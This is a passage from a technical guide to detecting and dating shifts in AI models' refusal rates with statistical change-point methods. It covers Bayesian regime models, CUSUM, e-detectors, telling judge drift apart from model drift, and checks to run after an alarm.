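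Large samples can also make the date look more certain than it is. With 20,000 probes a day and only one change allowed, moving the boundary by a day on the 60-day ramp typically changes the log-likelihood by eight or nine nats through chance alone. This noise may be enough to make the posterior settle on a single day. Song and colleagues propose analysing smaller samples drawn from the data to estimate how fast the error in the date shrinks as the sample grows, then basing the interval on that rate.

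### Finding the start and end of a ramp as it happens

In live detection, the method's estimate of normal behaviour also drifts along with the data, which delays detection. Browne (2022), in *A Change-dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change*, measured this delay on simulated series of 225 values with a standard deviation of 0.05. The mean stayed at 1 for 25 steps, fell linearly to 0.8 over the next 100, and stayed there for the last 100.

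Browne compared three methods. The first allows the mean to be constant or falling steadily, and treats the start and end of the fall as change points. The second is a conventional change-point model that was given the exact old and new means. The third is Adams and MacKay's Bayesian online method. Each had a stricter and a looser alarm threshold, and the delays in the table are averages over 30 trials.

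| Method | Delay for the start of the fall | Delay for the end of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Model of gradual change | 22 to 23 steps | 30 to 36 steps |
| Change-point model with known means | 60 to 65 steps | Never found |
| Bayesian online detection | 53 to 61 steps | Never found |

The two change-point methods each raised one alarm per series, about halfway through the fall. By then the mean had dropped by more than two standard deviations, whereas the gradual model raised its first alarm after a drop of less than one. The change-point methods could not report the end of the fall because they treated the change as already over. The only false alarm came from the gradual model, at the looser of the two thresholds.

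The second method was slow even though it was given both levels, so uncertainty about the means cannot explain its delay. Bayesian online detection had the additional problem of estimating the old mean partly from values that were already falling. The exact recursion for the left-to-right model updates its estimates in the same way, so it should have this problem too.

However, the experiment's setup favoured the gradual model. Browne gave it the starting mean, the noise level, the average length of each phase, and the slope to within 10%. Wider limits on the slope gave almost the same results but longer delays. When Browne allowed the mean to vary too much from step to step, the model could no longer distinguish a steady fall from a stable period.

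The data were also normally distributed and much more informative than daily refusal counts. By the formula for the loss, a constant mean would fit Browne's ramp 67 nats worse than the true line, about nine times the figure for the running example. The fall also began after 25 stable steps, while in the running example the rate is already rising on day 1. The experiment shows that assuming sudden change can more than double the delay, but an auditor with 200 probes a day should not expect to detect a ramp within three weeks.

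### Recognising a ramp in the output

Given enough data, the model splits a ramp into several small steps in the same direction, with uncertain dates. With 2,000 probes a day and average counts, it divides the gradual example into three regimes of about 20 days each, at 5.5%, 6.5% and 7.5%. The 95% interval for each boundary extends about eight days in either direction. For an abrupt jump from 5.5% to 6.5% with the same number of probes, it would extend only about one day.

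When there are only a few steps, the fact that they all go in the same direction is weak evidence of a gradual shift. If each step were equally likely to go up or down, two steps would go the same way half the time, and five would do so once in 16 times. A better check is to look for a slope inside the estimated regimes, because genuine regimes would have no slope beyond chance. In this example, each of the three regimes contains a rise of one percentage point, and together these rises amount to about four standard errors.

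The auditor can also analyse a random tenth of each day's probes. On the ramp with 20,000 probes a day, this would reduce the most probable number of regimes from six to three. Large, well-separated jumps would still be detectable in the smaller sample, but small ones might not be.

*Narrowest Significance Pursuit* (2020) formalizes these checks with a method that marks stretches of a series where the assumed shape must fail at some point. On a simulated signal made of sloping straight lines, the marked stretches were much longer in total when the method assumed constant pieces than when it assumed sloping ones. Assuming curved pieces gave almost the same total as assuming sloping ones, so the simpler sloping model was the better choice.

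A series can also contain both a ramp and a jump. *Narrowest-Over-Threshold Detection of Multiple Change-points and Change-point-like Features* (2016) fitted constant pieces to simulated signals with slopes and jumps. The method found far too many change points, but they typically included the true jumps. So an auditor should not discard the whole analysis when part of the series slopes. A large step with a precise date, among several small ones with uncertain dates, may well reflect a real update.

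### Giving each regime a slope

The most direct remedy is to let the rate change steadily within a regime. A straight line in the rate itself could eventually go below 0 or above 1, so it is safer to use the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{\theta_t}{1-\theta_t}=a_j+b_j\,(t-\bar t_j)$$

Here $a_j$ is the level of regime $j$, $b_j$ its slope per day and $\bar t_j$ its middle day. The rise from 5% to 8% is a change of 0.50 in log-odds. The probability of a segment's counts no longer has a simple formula, but the auditor can calculate it numerically for each of the 1,830 possible segments of a 60-day series and then use the exact recursion.

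Mastrantonio fitted a model with sloping regimes to 1,500 measurements of indoor radon, taken every ten minutes in central Italy. The model gave 99% probability to eight regimes, with changes about once a day. Earlier studies of radon had found similar intervals between changes, but nobody knows the true number of changes in this series. Mastrantonio did not fit a version without slopes, so the example does not show whether slopes prevent surplus regimes.

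Slopes are difficult to handle because a line can resemble a step. The table shows how much better each shape fits than a constant rate in the two versions of the running example, using average counts.

| True shape | Best single step (nats) | Straight line (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 22.4 | 16.7 |
| Gradual | 5.6 | 7.4 |

The line captures three quarters of the evidence for the abrupt shift, and it avoids the prior penalty for a change point. Suppose every regime has a slope, with a normal prior whose standard deviation is 0.5 in log-odds over 60 days. With $\beta=0.2$ and a flat prior for the levels, the posterior for the abrupt example then wrongly favours a single steady climb over a single change by roughly ten to one.

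A better prior makes slopes possible but uncommon. If each regime has a 10% prior probability of sloping, the posterior probability of a steady climb in the gradual example is about 96%. In the abrupt example, the posterior favours a change point over a climb by only about two to one, so the precise date that the constant-rate model gives for that shift depends heavily on its assumption that all changes are sudden. With 200 probes a day for 60 days, the auditor can be sure that the rate rose but not that it jumped. With 400 probes a day, the odds in favour of a jump rise to several hundred to one.

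### A smooth trend with jumps

Trends in live traffic are rarely linear, so an auditor may prefer a model that adds jumps to a trend of unspecified shape. *Change-point regression with a smooth additive disturbance* (2021) develops a method of this kind and compares it with PELT, a standard method for fitting piecewise-constant signals. PELT did better when the signal was piecewise constant, but greatly overestimated the number of changes when it was not.

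However, the auditor has to decide how quickly the trend can bend. A trend that can bend quickly absorbs real jumps, while one that is too stiff leaves curvature that appears as false jumps. The method's default setting performed poorly in the simulations, and the paper calls choosing the setting a challenging research problem.

Brandenberger, Mossel and Sridhar (2025), in *Detecting abrupt changes in point processes*, study how large a jump must be to stand out from an unknown trend. Their method fits a smooth curve to the events just before a given moment, extends it forward and compares this forecast with what happened. They prove that if the usual number of events is of order $B$, the method can find jumps much larger than $\sqrt B$, while jumps much smaller than that can be impossible for any method to find. With 1,000 expected refusals a day, $\sqrt B$ is about 32. The result holds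 in the limit of very many events, and it allows for jumps that fade quickly, so a lasting shift may be easier to find.

Allowing for a trend makes the comparison noisier. If $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the refusal totals for three successive ten-day periods, a test that assumes a constant rate uses $c_3-c_2$. A test that allows for a linear trend compares $c_3$ with the straight-line forecast $2c_2-c_1$. The difference, $c_3-2c_2+c_1$, averages zero whenever the rate changes linearly. If the rate jumps from 5% to 8% at the start of the third period, with 200 probes a day, the difference is 3.9 standard errors in the first test and only 2.4 in the second. A steady climb will not register as a jump in the second test, but that test needs two to three times as many probes to detect a real jump equally well.

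### A rollout with known shares

If the provider publishes its rollout schedule, the auditor knows each version's share of traffic on each day and does not have to guess the shape of the curve. The auditor can put those shares into the formula given earlier for Anthropic's 2025 routing bug, which averages the rates of two versions, and only the two fixed rates are unknown.

Suppose the gradual example is a rollout in which the new version's share grows evenly from zero to 100%. With flat priors, the Bayes factor for two different rates against one is then about 32 (3.5 nats), compared with 1.2 nats for a single step on an unknown date. The analysis also estimates the old and new versions' rates, each to within about 0.9 percentage points. These estimates are more useful than a slope because they include the rate for the version every user will have once the rollout is complete.

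Without the rollout schedule, the counts determine only the product of the share and the difference between the rates. A small share of requests with a much higher refusal rate looks the same as a large share with a slightly higher one. Outsiders learned what share of requests the routing bug affected in its worst hour only after Anthropic had fixed it. A provider that wants outside audits to work during gradual rollouts could publish the daily shares without revealing anything about the model itself.

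### Testing for a change that matters

Often the auditor only needs to know whether the rate has moved too far from where it was, not the shape of the change. Bastian and Dette (2025) give a test for this in *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series*. The auditor chooses a baseline period and a tolerance $\Delta$. The null hypothesis is that the mean stays within $\Delta$ of the baseline average afterwards. The test compares the baseline average with the average of every later window above a minimum length, and allows for the large number of short windows. It works for slopes, jumps and mixtures of the two.

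The simulated series combined a wave with an accelerating climb, and the tolerance was 1. With independent noise and 200 observations, the test detected a maximum deviation of 1.45 in 87% of series, compared with 0.2% for an earlier method. It detected a deviation of 1.13 in only 5.5% of series with 200 observations and 15% with 1,000. When the deviation was exactly 1, the test raised a false alarm in at most 1.5% of series. The false alarm rate reached 6.7%, slightly above the intended 5%, when noise carried over from one observation to the next.

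The running example is difficult for such a test. If the first 15 days serve as the baseline, their average is already 5.4%, because the climb has begun. The last 20 days average 7.5%, which exceeds the baseline plus a tolerance of one percentage point by about two standard errors. That is too little for the test to detect a shift once it corrects for all the windows it examines. With 2,000 probes a day, the excess would be about six standard errors. An auditor who collected a long baseline before the climb would do somewhat better with the same number of probes per day.

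The auditor chooses the tolerance by judging how large a change would affect users. When no value is obvious, Bastian and Dette suggest finding the smallest tolerance that the test does not reject. The auditor can then report that the rate has moved by at least that amount, with a 5% risk of error, and readers can decide whether it matters to them.

They also estimate when the deviation first exceeded the tolerance. In simulations with 500 observations, this happened 79% of the way through the series. With independent noise, the estimates averaged 81%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. When noise carried over from one observation to the next, the standard deviation was 11 points, and some estimates picked an earlier peak that had stayed within the tolerance. This date has a clear meaning on a ramp, unlike the boundary between two artificial regimes, but it depends on the tolerance,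 so the auditor should always report the tolerance with it.

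## Raising an alarm and finding its cause

On day 40 of the abrupt example, the left-to-right model gives a 93% probability that the refusal rate has changed. The auditor has to decide whether to raise an alarm or wait for more counts.

The most useful quantity to watch is the probability that the rate has changed at least once since monitoring began. In the exact recursion, this is one minus the probability that the current regime is as old as the series. The probability of a change on a single date is a worse trigger because the evidence for a change is spread across neighbouring dates. Even with all 60 days of data, the probability of a change on day 30 is only about 61%. Murph and colleagues compare each date's probability with a cutoff, 0.5 by default. That rule could miss a change that had almost certainly occurred if three neighbouring dates had probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%.

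An auditor who cares only about sizeable shifts can track the probability that today's rate is at least one percentage point above the baseline. On day 40 this threshold makes little difference, because the 95% interval for the rise starts at 1.7 points.

After a change, the probability that one has occurred stays near 100%, so the auditor needs a new baseline to detect the next change. *Bagel* fixes the change at its most probable date and uses the data since then as the new baseline.

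### Setting the threshold

Suppose a false alarm costs $F$ and each day of an undetected change costs $c$. If the probability of a change is $p$, raising the alarm now costs $(1-p)F$ on average, while waiting another day costs at least $pc$. The auditor should therefore stop waiting as soon as

$$p \ge \frac{F}{F+c}$$

If a false alarm is as harmful as leaving a shift undetected for 20 days, this limit is 95%. The best threshold may be lower, because the auditor may be almost as uncertain after seeing the next day's count.

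Costs are hard to estimate, so it is often easier to choose a tolerable false-alarm rate and find the threshold by simulation. The auditor simulates 1,000 series of 60 days with no change, runs the model on each one day by day, and records the highest probability of a change that each series reaches. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is the value that only 50 of the 1,000 series exceed. The standard error of that rate is about 0.7 percentage points. *Bagel* uses this procedure with 500 series of 2,000 observations.

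The simulated series must have the same noise as the real ones. For live traffic, the auditor can reuse blocks of consecutive days from a stable period, which preserves any tendency for days with high rates to follow one another. *Bagel* does this with request data from a language-model service.

A 5% chance of a false alarm in 60 days is roughly one false alarm every 1,200 days. An auditor who watches 20 independent topics with the same threshold would expect a false alarm about every 60 days.

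### A 95% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate

If the model and its prior are correct, at most 5% of the alarms raised at a 95% threshold are false, however often the auditor checks. The false-alarm rate, which is the share of stable series that ever trigger an alarm, need not be 5%. With $\beta=0.2$, the prior implies that 41% of 60-day series have no change. Even if that prior is exactly right, up to 7.6% of those stable series could trigger an alarm while false alarms stay within 5% of all alarms.

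The promise also depends on the prior. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) point out in *Bayes with No Shame* that Bayesian predictions are martingales only under the distribution of data that the prior implies. In a martingale, the next value equals the current one on average. Suppose the auditor's prior gives a 59% chance of a change in 60 days, but only 5% of services change in that time. The prior odds are too high by a factor of about 27. When the model reports 95% on day 60, the true probability is about 41%, so most alarms at that level would be false.

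A larger $\beta$ makes false alarms more likely. With $\beta=1$, the prior probability of no change in $T$ days is $1/T$, so the prior probability of a change reaches 95% by day 20. Informative counts from a stable service would lower this probability, but a service that completes only a few probes a day could trigger an alarm with no evidence of a shift.

When the auditor checks daily, a fixed threshold on the posterior probability of a change requires less and less evidence, because the prior probability of at least one change grows as the series gets longer. With $\beta=0.2$, reaching 95% takes a Bayes factor of 95 on day 2 but only about 13 on day 60. *Bagel* avoids this by keeping the prior probability of a past change constant, on the grounds that an earlier change would probably have triggered an alarm already. A fixed threshold on the posterior probability is then equivalent to a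 fixed threshold on the Bayes factor. If the auditor calibrates the threshold on change-free series, the choice of prior probability does not affect when the alarm goes off.

### CUSUM, Page-Hinkley and betting

CUSUM needs no prior, but the auditor has to specify the rates before and after the change. For a rise from 5% to 8% with 200 probes a day, the running total of evidence is

$$S_t=\max\{0,\;S_{t-1}+0.502\,y_t-6.42\}$$

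A day with 13 or more refusals raises the CUSUM total, and a day with 12 or fewer lowers it. At the old rate, the total falls by an average of 1.4 nats a day until it reaches zero, and at the new rate it rises by an average of 1.6. With a threshold of 7.1 nats and average counts, the alarm comes on the fifth day after the change. The left-to-right model passes 95% on the eleventh. The comparison favors CUSUM, which is given both rates in advance. The two thresholds also have different false-alarm rates. If the rate rose only to 6.5%, the CUSUM total would have almost no upward drift, and an alarm would depend on a run of days with high counts.

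The Page-Hinkley test adds up how far each observation lies above the average, minus a small tolerance, and raises an alarm when the sum rises more than a set threshold above its lowest point. It does not need a probability model for the counts, but the threshold is meaningless until the auditor calibrates it on stable data.

Betting-based methods treat monitoring as a game that nobody can expect to win while the rate stays the same. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each response. If $x_i$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the baseline rate is $q$, the wealth after $n$ responses is

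$$W_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[1+\lambda_i(x_i-q)\bigr]$$

The auditor must choose each stake $\lambda_i$ before seeing the response. At the baseline rate, the expected multiplier is 1, so the wealth is an e-process and the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, no matter how often the auditor looks. With $q=0.05$ and a stake of 0.63, a refusal multiplies the wealth by 1.6 and any other response multiplies it by 0.968. These multipliers are the likelihood ratios whose logarithms CUSUM adds up, so an auditor who knows the new rate gets the same evidence from betting as from CUSUM.

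A single e-process detects late changes poorly because its betting wealth shrinks during the stable months. *E-detectors* (2022) solves this by starting a new e-process at every time step and taking either the largest wealth, as in CUSUM, or the sum, as in the older Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. *Bagel* notes that its Bayes factor resembles the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic when all change dates are equally likely, so the Bayesian and betting approaches are more similar than they appear.

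With a threshold of $A$, an e-detector runs for at least $A$ checks on average before a false alarm. The definition of an e-detector also implies that the chance of a false alarm within $T$ checks is at most $T/A$. A threshold of 1,200, or 7.1 nats, therefore limits the risk over 60 daily checks to 5%, and it can be set without simulation. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-detectors are the first change detectors with a provable guarantee of this kind for many problems in which the distribution of the data is unknown.

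The guarantee also holds for a fixed list of probes if the responses are independent and the auditor checks once a day, because differences between prompts can only lower the expected daily multiplier. An error in the baseline is more serious. After 30 days, the true rate could be 5.6% instead of 5%, and the expected daily multiplier would then be about 2. Betting against 5.6% restores the guarantee for any baseline up to that rate, but delays the alarm in the running example from the fifth day to the eighth.

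If the new rate is unknown, the auditor can average the wealth of several bettors with different stakes. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) points out that each bettor needs only constant computation and memory.

| Method | What the auditor must supply | Control of false alarms | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Old and new rates | Guaranteed if the old rate is right | An alarm and a rough start date |
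| Page-Hinkley | Baseline, tolerance and threshold | By calibration on stable data | An alarm and a rough start date |
| E-detector | Baseline and stakes | Guaranteed if the baseline is right | An alarm and a rough start date |
| Left-to-right model | Priors and a noise model | By simulation | Probabilities for dates, rates and the number of regimes |

### When the judge changes

All of these methods can raise an alarm when the judge has changed but the deployed model has not. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, built a monitor to distinguish changes in the judge from changes in the model and tested it on HelpSteer2 (chatbot responses) and TL;DR (summaries). Each dataset has about 1,500 items with human ratings, on five quality scales for the responses and four for the summaries. Li converted all scores to a range from 0 to 1.

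A cheap language model scored every item, and a stronger one, the judge, scored a random 30%. The main monitor combined the two sets of scores and looked for a drop in quality within each topic. To detect changes in the judge itself, Li set aside 200 anchor items with fixed human ratings. After every five items in the stream, the judge rescored a randomly chosen anchor. A change in the product cannot affect these old items, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings shifts, the judge must have changed.

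A betting process tracked this gap in both directions on every scale. Li's rule attributed an alarm to the judge if the anchors triggered one before the main monitor did, or within a set number of items afterward. If the main monitor raised an alarm and the anchors had not done so by then, the rule attributed it to the system.

Li ran 60 simulated streams per condition, each with 1,200 items and any change at item 300. Two of the three judge changes were real. In one, a newer version of Gemini replaced the judge and scored most scales higher, by at most 0.07. In the other, the same judge received a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores by between 0.04 and 0.23. The third was an artificial drop of 0.25. Li also compared the betting process with two other detectors on the same anchor scores.

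| Detector | False alarms on stable streams | New version detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Page-Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |
| Betting process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |

The first figure in each cell is for the chatbot responses and the second is for the summaries. The z-test compared a moving window of recent scores with the baseline after every new anchor score, at the usual 5% significance level. Li describes this as standard industry practice. Each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the test was run up to 240 times per stream. In 16 of the 60 chatbot streams with a change, the z-test raised an alarm before the change happened.

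Li calibrated Page-Hinkley on 60 separate stable streams to a false-alarm rate of 10%. On the chatbot responses, it detected the new judge version in 8% of streams, no more often than it raised an alarm when nothing had changed. It worked better on larger changes, but it needed 295 items to detect the artificial drop, compared with 120 for the betting process. These results do not show that Page-Hinkley is always weaker, because its threshold came from only 60 streams and an auditor with a long stable record could calibrate it more precisely. The betting process was also slow to detect the subtle change, with a median delay of about 500 items.

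The rule needed enough anchors to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the system. The stricter judge prompt lowered scores, which could look like a worse product in the main monitor. When the rule allowed the anchors to lag by up to 300 items, it correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 streams of chatbot responses and in all 120 streams of summaries. When the lag was limited to 50 items, it wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 29 chatbot streams and 5 summary streams. With the artificial drop and only 50 anchors, one every 20 items, the rule attributed the drop to the system in most streams, because the main monitor reacted long before the anchors did.

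If the judge and the system change together, the method reports only a change in the judge, so a real decline can go unreported until the auditor has recalibrated the judge. A change in the judge on only one topic is also hard to detect, because it barely moves the pooled anchor scores. The main monitor missed 17 of 60 real declines on the chatbot responses. The full method cost about 64% as much as having the stronger judge score every item.

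For refusals, the anchors can be stored responses that people have labelled as refusals or not. The two judges that Larsen compared gave refusal rates 6.6 percentage points apart on the same responses. On 200 similar anchors, switching from one judge to the other would change the number of refusals by a net 13 or so. The auditor should include many evasive and partial answers, because judges are most likely to disagree about those.

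### When the Bayesian model is worth the work

A simple detector is better when the auditor has a long baseline, knows which direction of change matters and needs an alarm with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. It also suits large numbers of series and live traffic whose noise is hard to model. The auditor doesn't have to justify a value of $\beta$, and another auditor can check the calculation in a spreadsheet.

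The Bayesian model is worth the extra work when an auditor wants to reconstruct what happened over several months. The changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 produced seven regimes, some only three or four days long. CUSUM restarts from zero after each alarm and can look for only one change at a time. The Bayesian model uses data from later days to date earlier changes, and its posterior shows how uncertain each date is. A shared-level model can also estimate the probability that a rollback restored the old rate exactly, while a simple detector would show only that the rate had fallen. An auditor can use an e-detector for the daily alarm and run the Bayesian model on the full series when the alarm goes off.

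The exact recursion is fast enough for daily counts, but a monitor that updates after every request needs a shortcut. The usual shortcut drops the least probable change dates. *Bagel* instead merges neighbouring dates that imply similar behaviour after the change, so no date disappears. In one simulation with a limit of 50 candidate dates, the average detection delay was 282 observations for both the exact method and *Bagel*, and 306 when the algorithm dropped dates. The effect on dating the change was much larger. The set of dates meant to hold 95% of the probability missed that target by 57 percentage points with dropping and by 0.3 with merging. *Bagel* assumes normally distributed data and at most one change at a time, so it would need to be adapted for refusal counts.

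Large changes can also hide small ones. In early simulations, Murph and colleagues noticed that when a series contained a major change, their system, Bayes Watch, sometimes missed a subtle one that it would normally have found. The major change distorted the system's initial estimate of how widely the data vary, which made it less likely to accept further changes. They recommend rerunning the analysis on only the data after the large change.

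A left-to-right model of refusal counts avoids this fault if the auditor fixes the base distribution and the noise level in advance, but it can still have the fault if the auditor estimates the noise from the whole series. A jump from 5% to 77% would then make ordinary days look extremely variable, and the model would miss a later shift of three percentage points.

Tracking refusal rates also misses changes that nobody thought to count. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a betting method that searches for what has changed. In one version, a language model reads the past texts, proposes yes-or-no questions whose answers may have shifted, and uses them to bet on the next text. The bets may depend on all earlier observations in the stream. The baseline comes from a separate set of texts from before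 the change, and 30 texts were enough to control false alarms in the paper's experiments. The false-alarm guarantee is approximate and becomes exact only as this set grows without limit.

In a test on a known update to an AI tool that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, the adaptive monitors detected the update much faster than monitors with a fixed measure. The proposed questions suggested that clinicians had to restructure the notes or delete irrelevant content less often, which matched feedback from rheumatologists. An auditor could use such a monitor alongside the refusal count to find out which kinds of answer had changed.

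### After the alarm

The auditor should first save the raw responses and the settings of every component, since some of these may be gone within days. Murph and colleagues found that results for a heart test began to go missing more often from hospital data in February 2020. Several years later, they could not establish why.

The judge is the quickest thing to check. The auditor can relabel old and new responses in one batch, using the same judge for both. If the shift disappears, the judge had changed. If the shift remains, a person should still label a sample of the new responses, because anchors can reveal a change in the judge but not whether it correctly labels refusals as the model now words them.

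The auditor should next confirm that the probes before and after the change used the same prompts, route, account and temperature, and that no new kind of error code appeared. A faulty data feed can look just like a change in behaviour. In June 2020, such a fault stopped data on patients' past use of care from reaching the Mayo Clinic's palliative-care model, and the affected variables dropped to zero. Staff noticed only several days later. Murph and colleagues afterwards ran Bayes Watch on the same data and concluded that it would have detected the fault on the first day. For live traffic, the auditor should also recalculate the rate with fixed topic weights. If the shift then disappears, the mix of topics in users' questions had changed.

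If the shift survives these checks, the auditor can confirm it with fresh data, because the counts that set off an alarm tend to be high partly by luck and so exaggerate the change. The auditor can send 1,400 extra probes in one day instead of waiting a week. If the rate really is 8%, these probes alone would give a Bayes factor of about 140 against the 30-day baseline, assuming average counts. Comparing responses prompt by prompt then shows which subjects the change affects.

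Xie lists possible responses to an alarm, including recalibration, an audit, human review, a fallback system and suspension of the affected feature. A company that relies on the model might switch to an older version while it investigates.

### Comparing the date with the release log

An alarm can come well after the change that caused it, so the auditor should compare the release log with the interval estimated for the change, not with the day of the alarm. In *Bagel*'s analysis of a language-model service, the three alarms came 35 minutes, 23 hours and 100 minutes after the estimated changes. In the running example, the alarm comes around day 41, but the interval runs from day 28 to day 32. The interval should come from the analysis that gives every day the same prior probability of a change, so that a match with a release does not partly reflect the auditor's assumption about when the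 change happened.

An announcement can easily fall within the estimated interval by coincidence. If a provider makes announcements at random times, averaging one every ten days, a five-day interval has a 39% chance of containing at least one. How strong a match is as evidence of the cause depends on how common unannounced changes are, which nobody outside the company knows. Suppose the interval contains one release, and releases alter the refusal rate 30% of the time. If unannounced changes occur on 1% of days, the release is about six times as likely to be the cause as an unannounced change. If they occur on 5% of days, the two explanations are almost equally likely.

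Even when a shift really is linked to a date, the date may not identify the cause. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and instructed Claude Code's model to write shorter answers, so a shift that began that day could have come from either change. A release can also attract new users with different questions, and if the judge comes from the same provider, it may change on the same day as the model. Zhou and colleagues warn that their monitor may pick out a shift that only accompanies the root cause.

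If the provider still offers the previous dated version, the auditor can get much better evidence by sending both versions the same probes on the same day and labeling the responses with the same judge. A difference between the versions then cannot come from the judge, the prompts or the date. If both versions refuse more often than before, the cause is probably something they share, such as a safety filter. This test cannot determine whether a difference comes from the model or from a system prompt that changed with it.

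A provider can also test whether an update caused a shift by rolling it back. If the refusal rate rises with the update, falls when the provider withdraws it and rises again when the provider restores it, the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. An outsider cannot arrange a rollback and usually needs the provider to confirm the cause, as Parasail did for its hardware switch.
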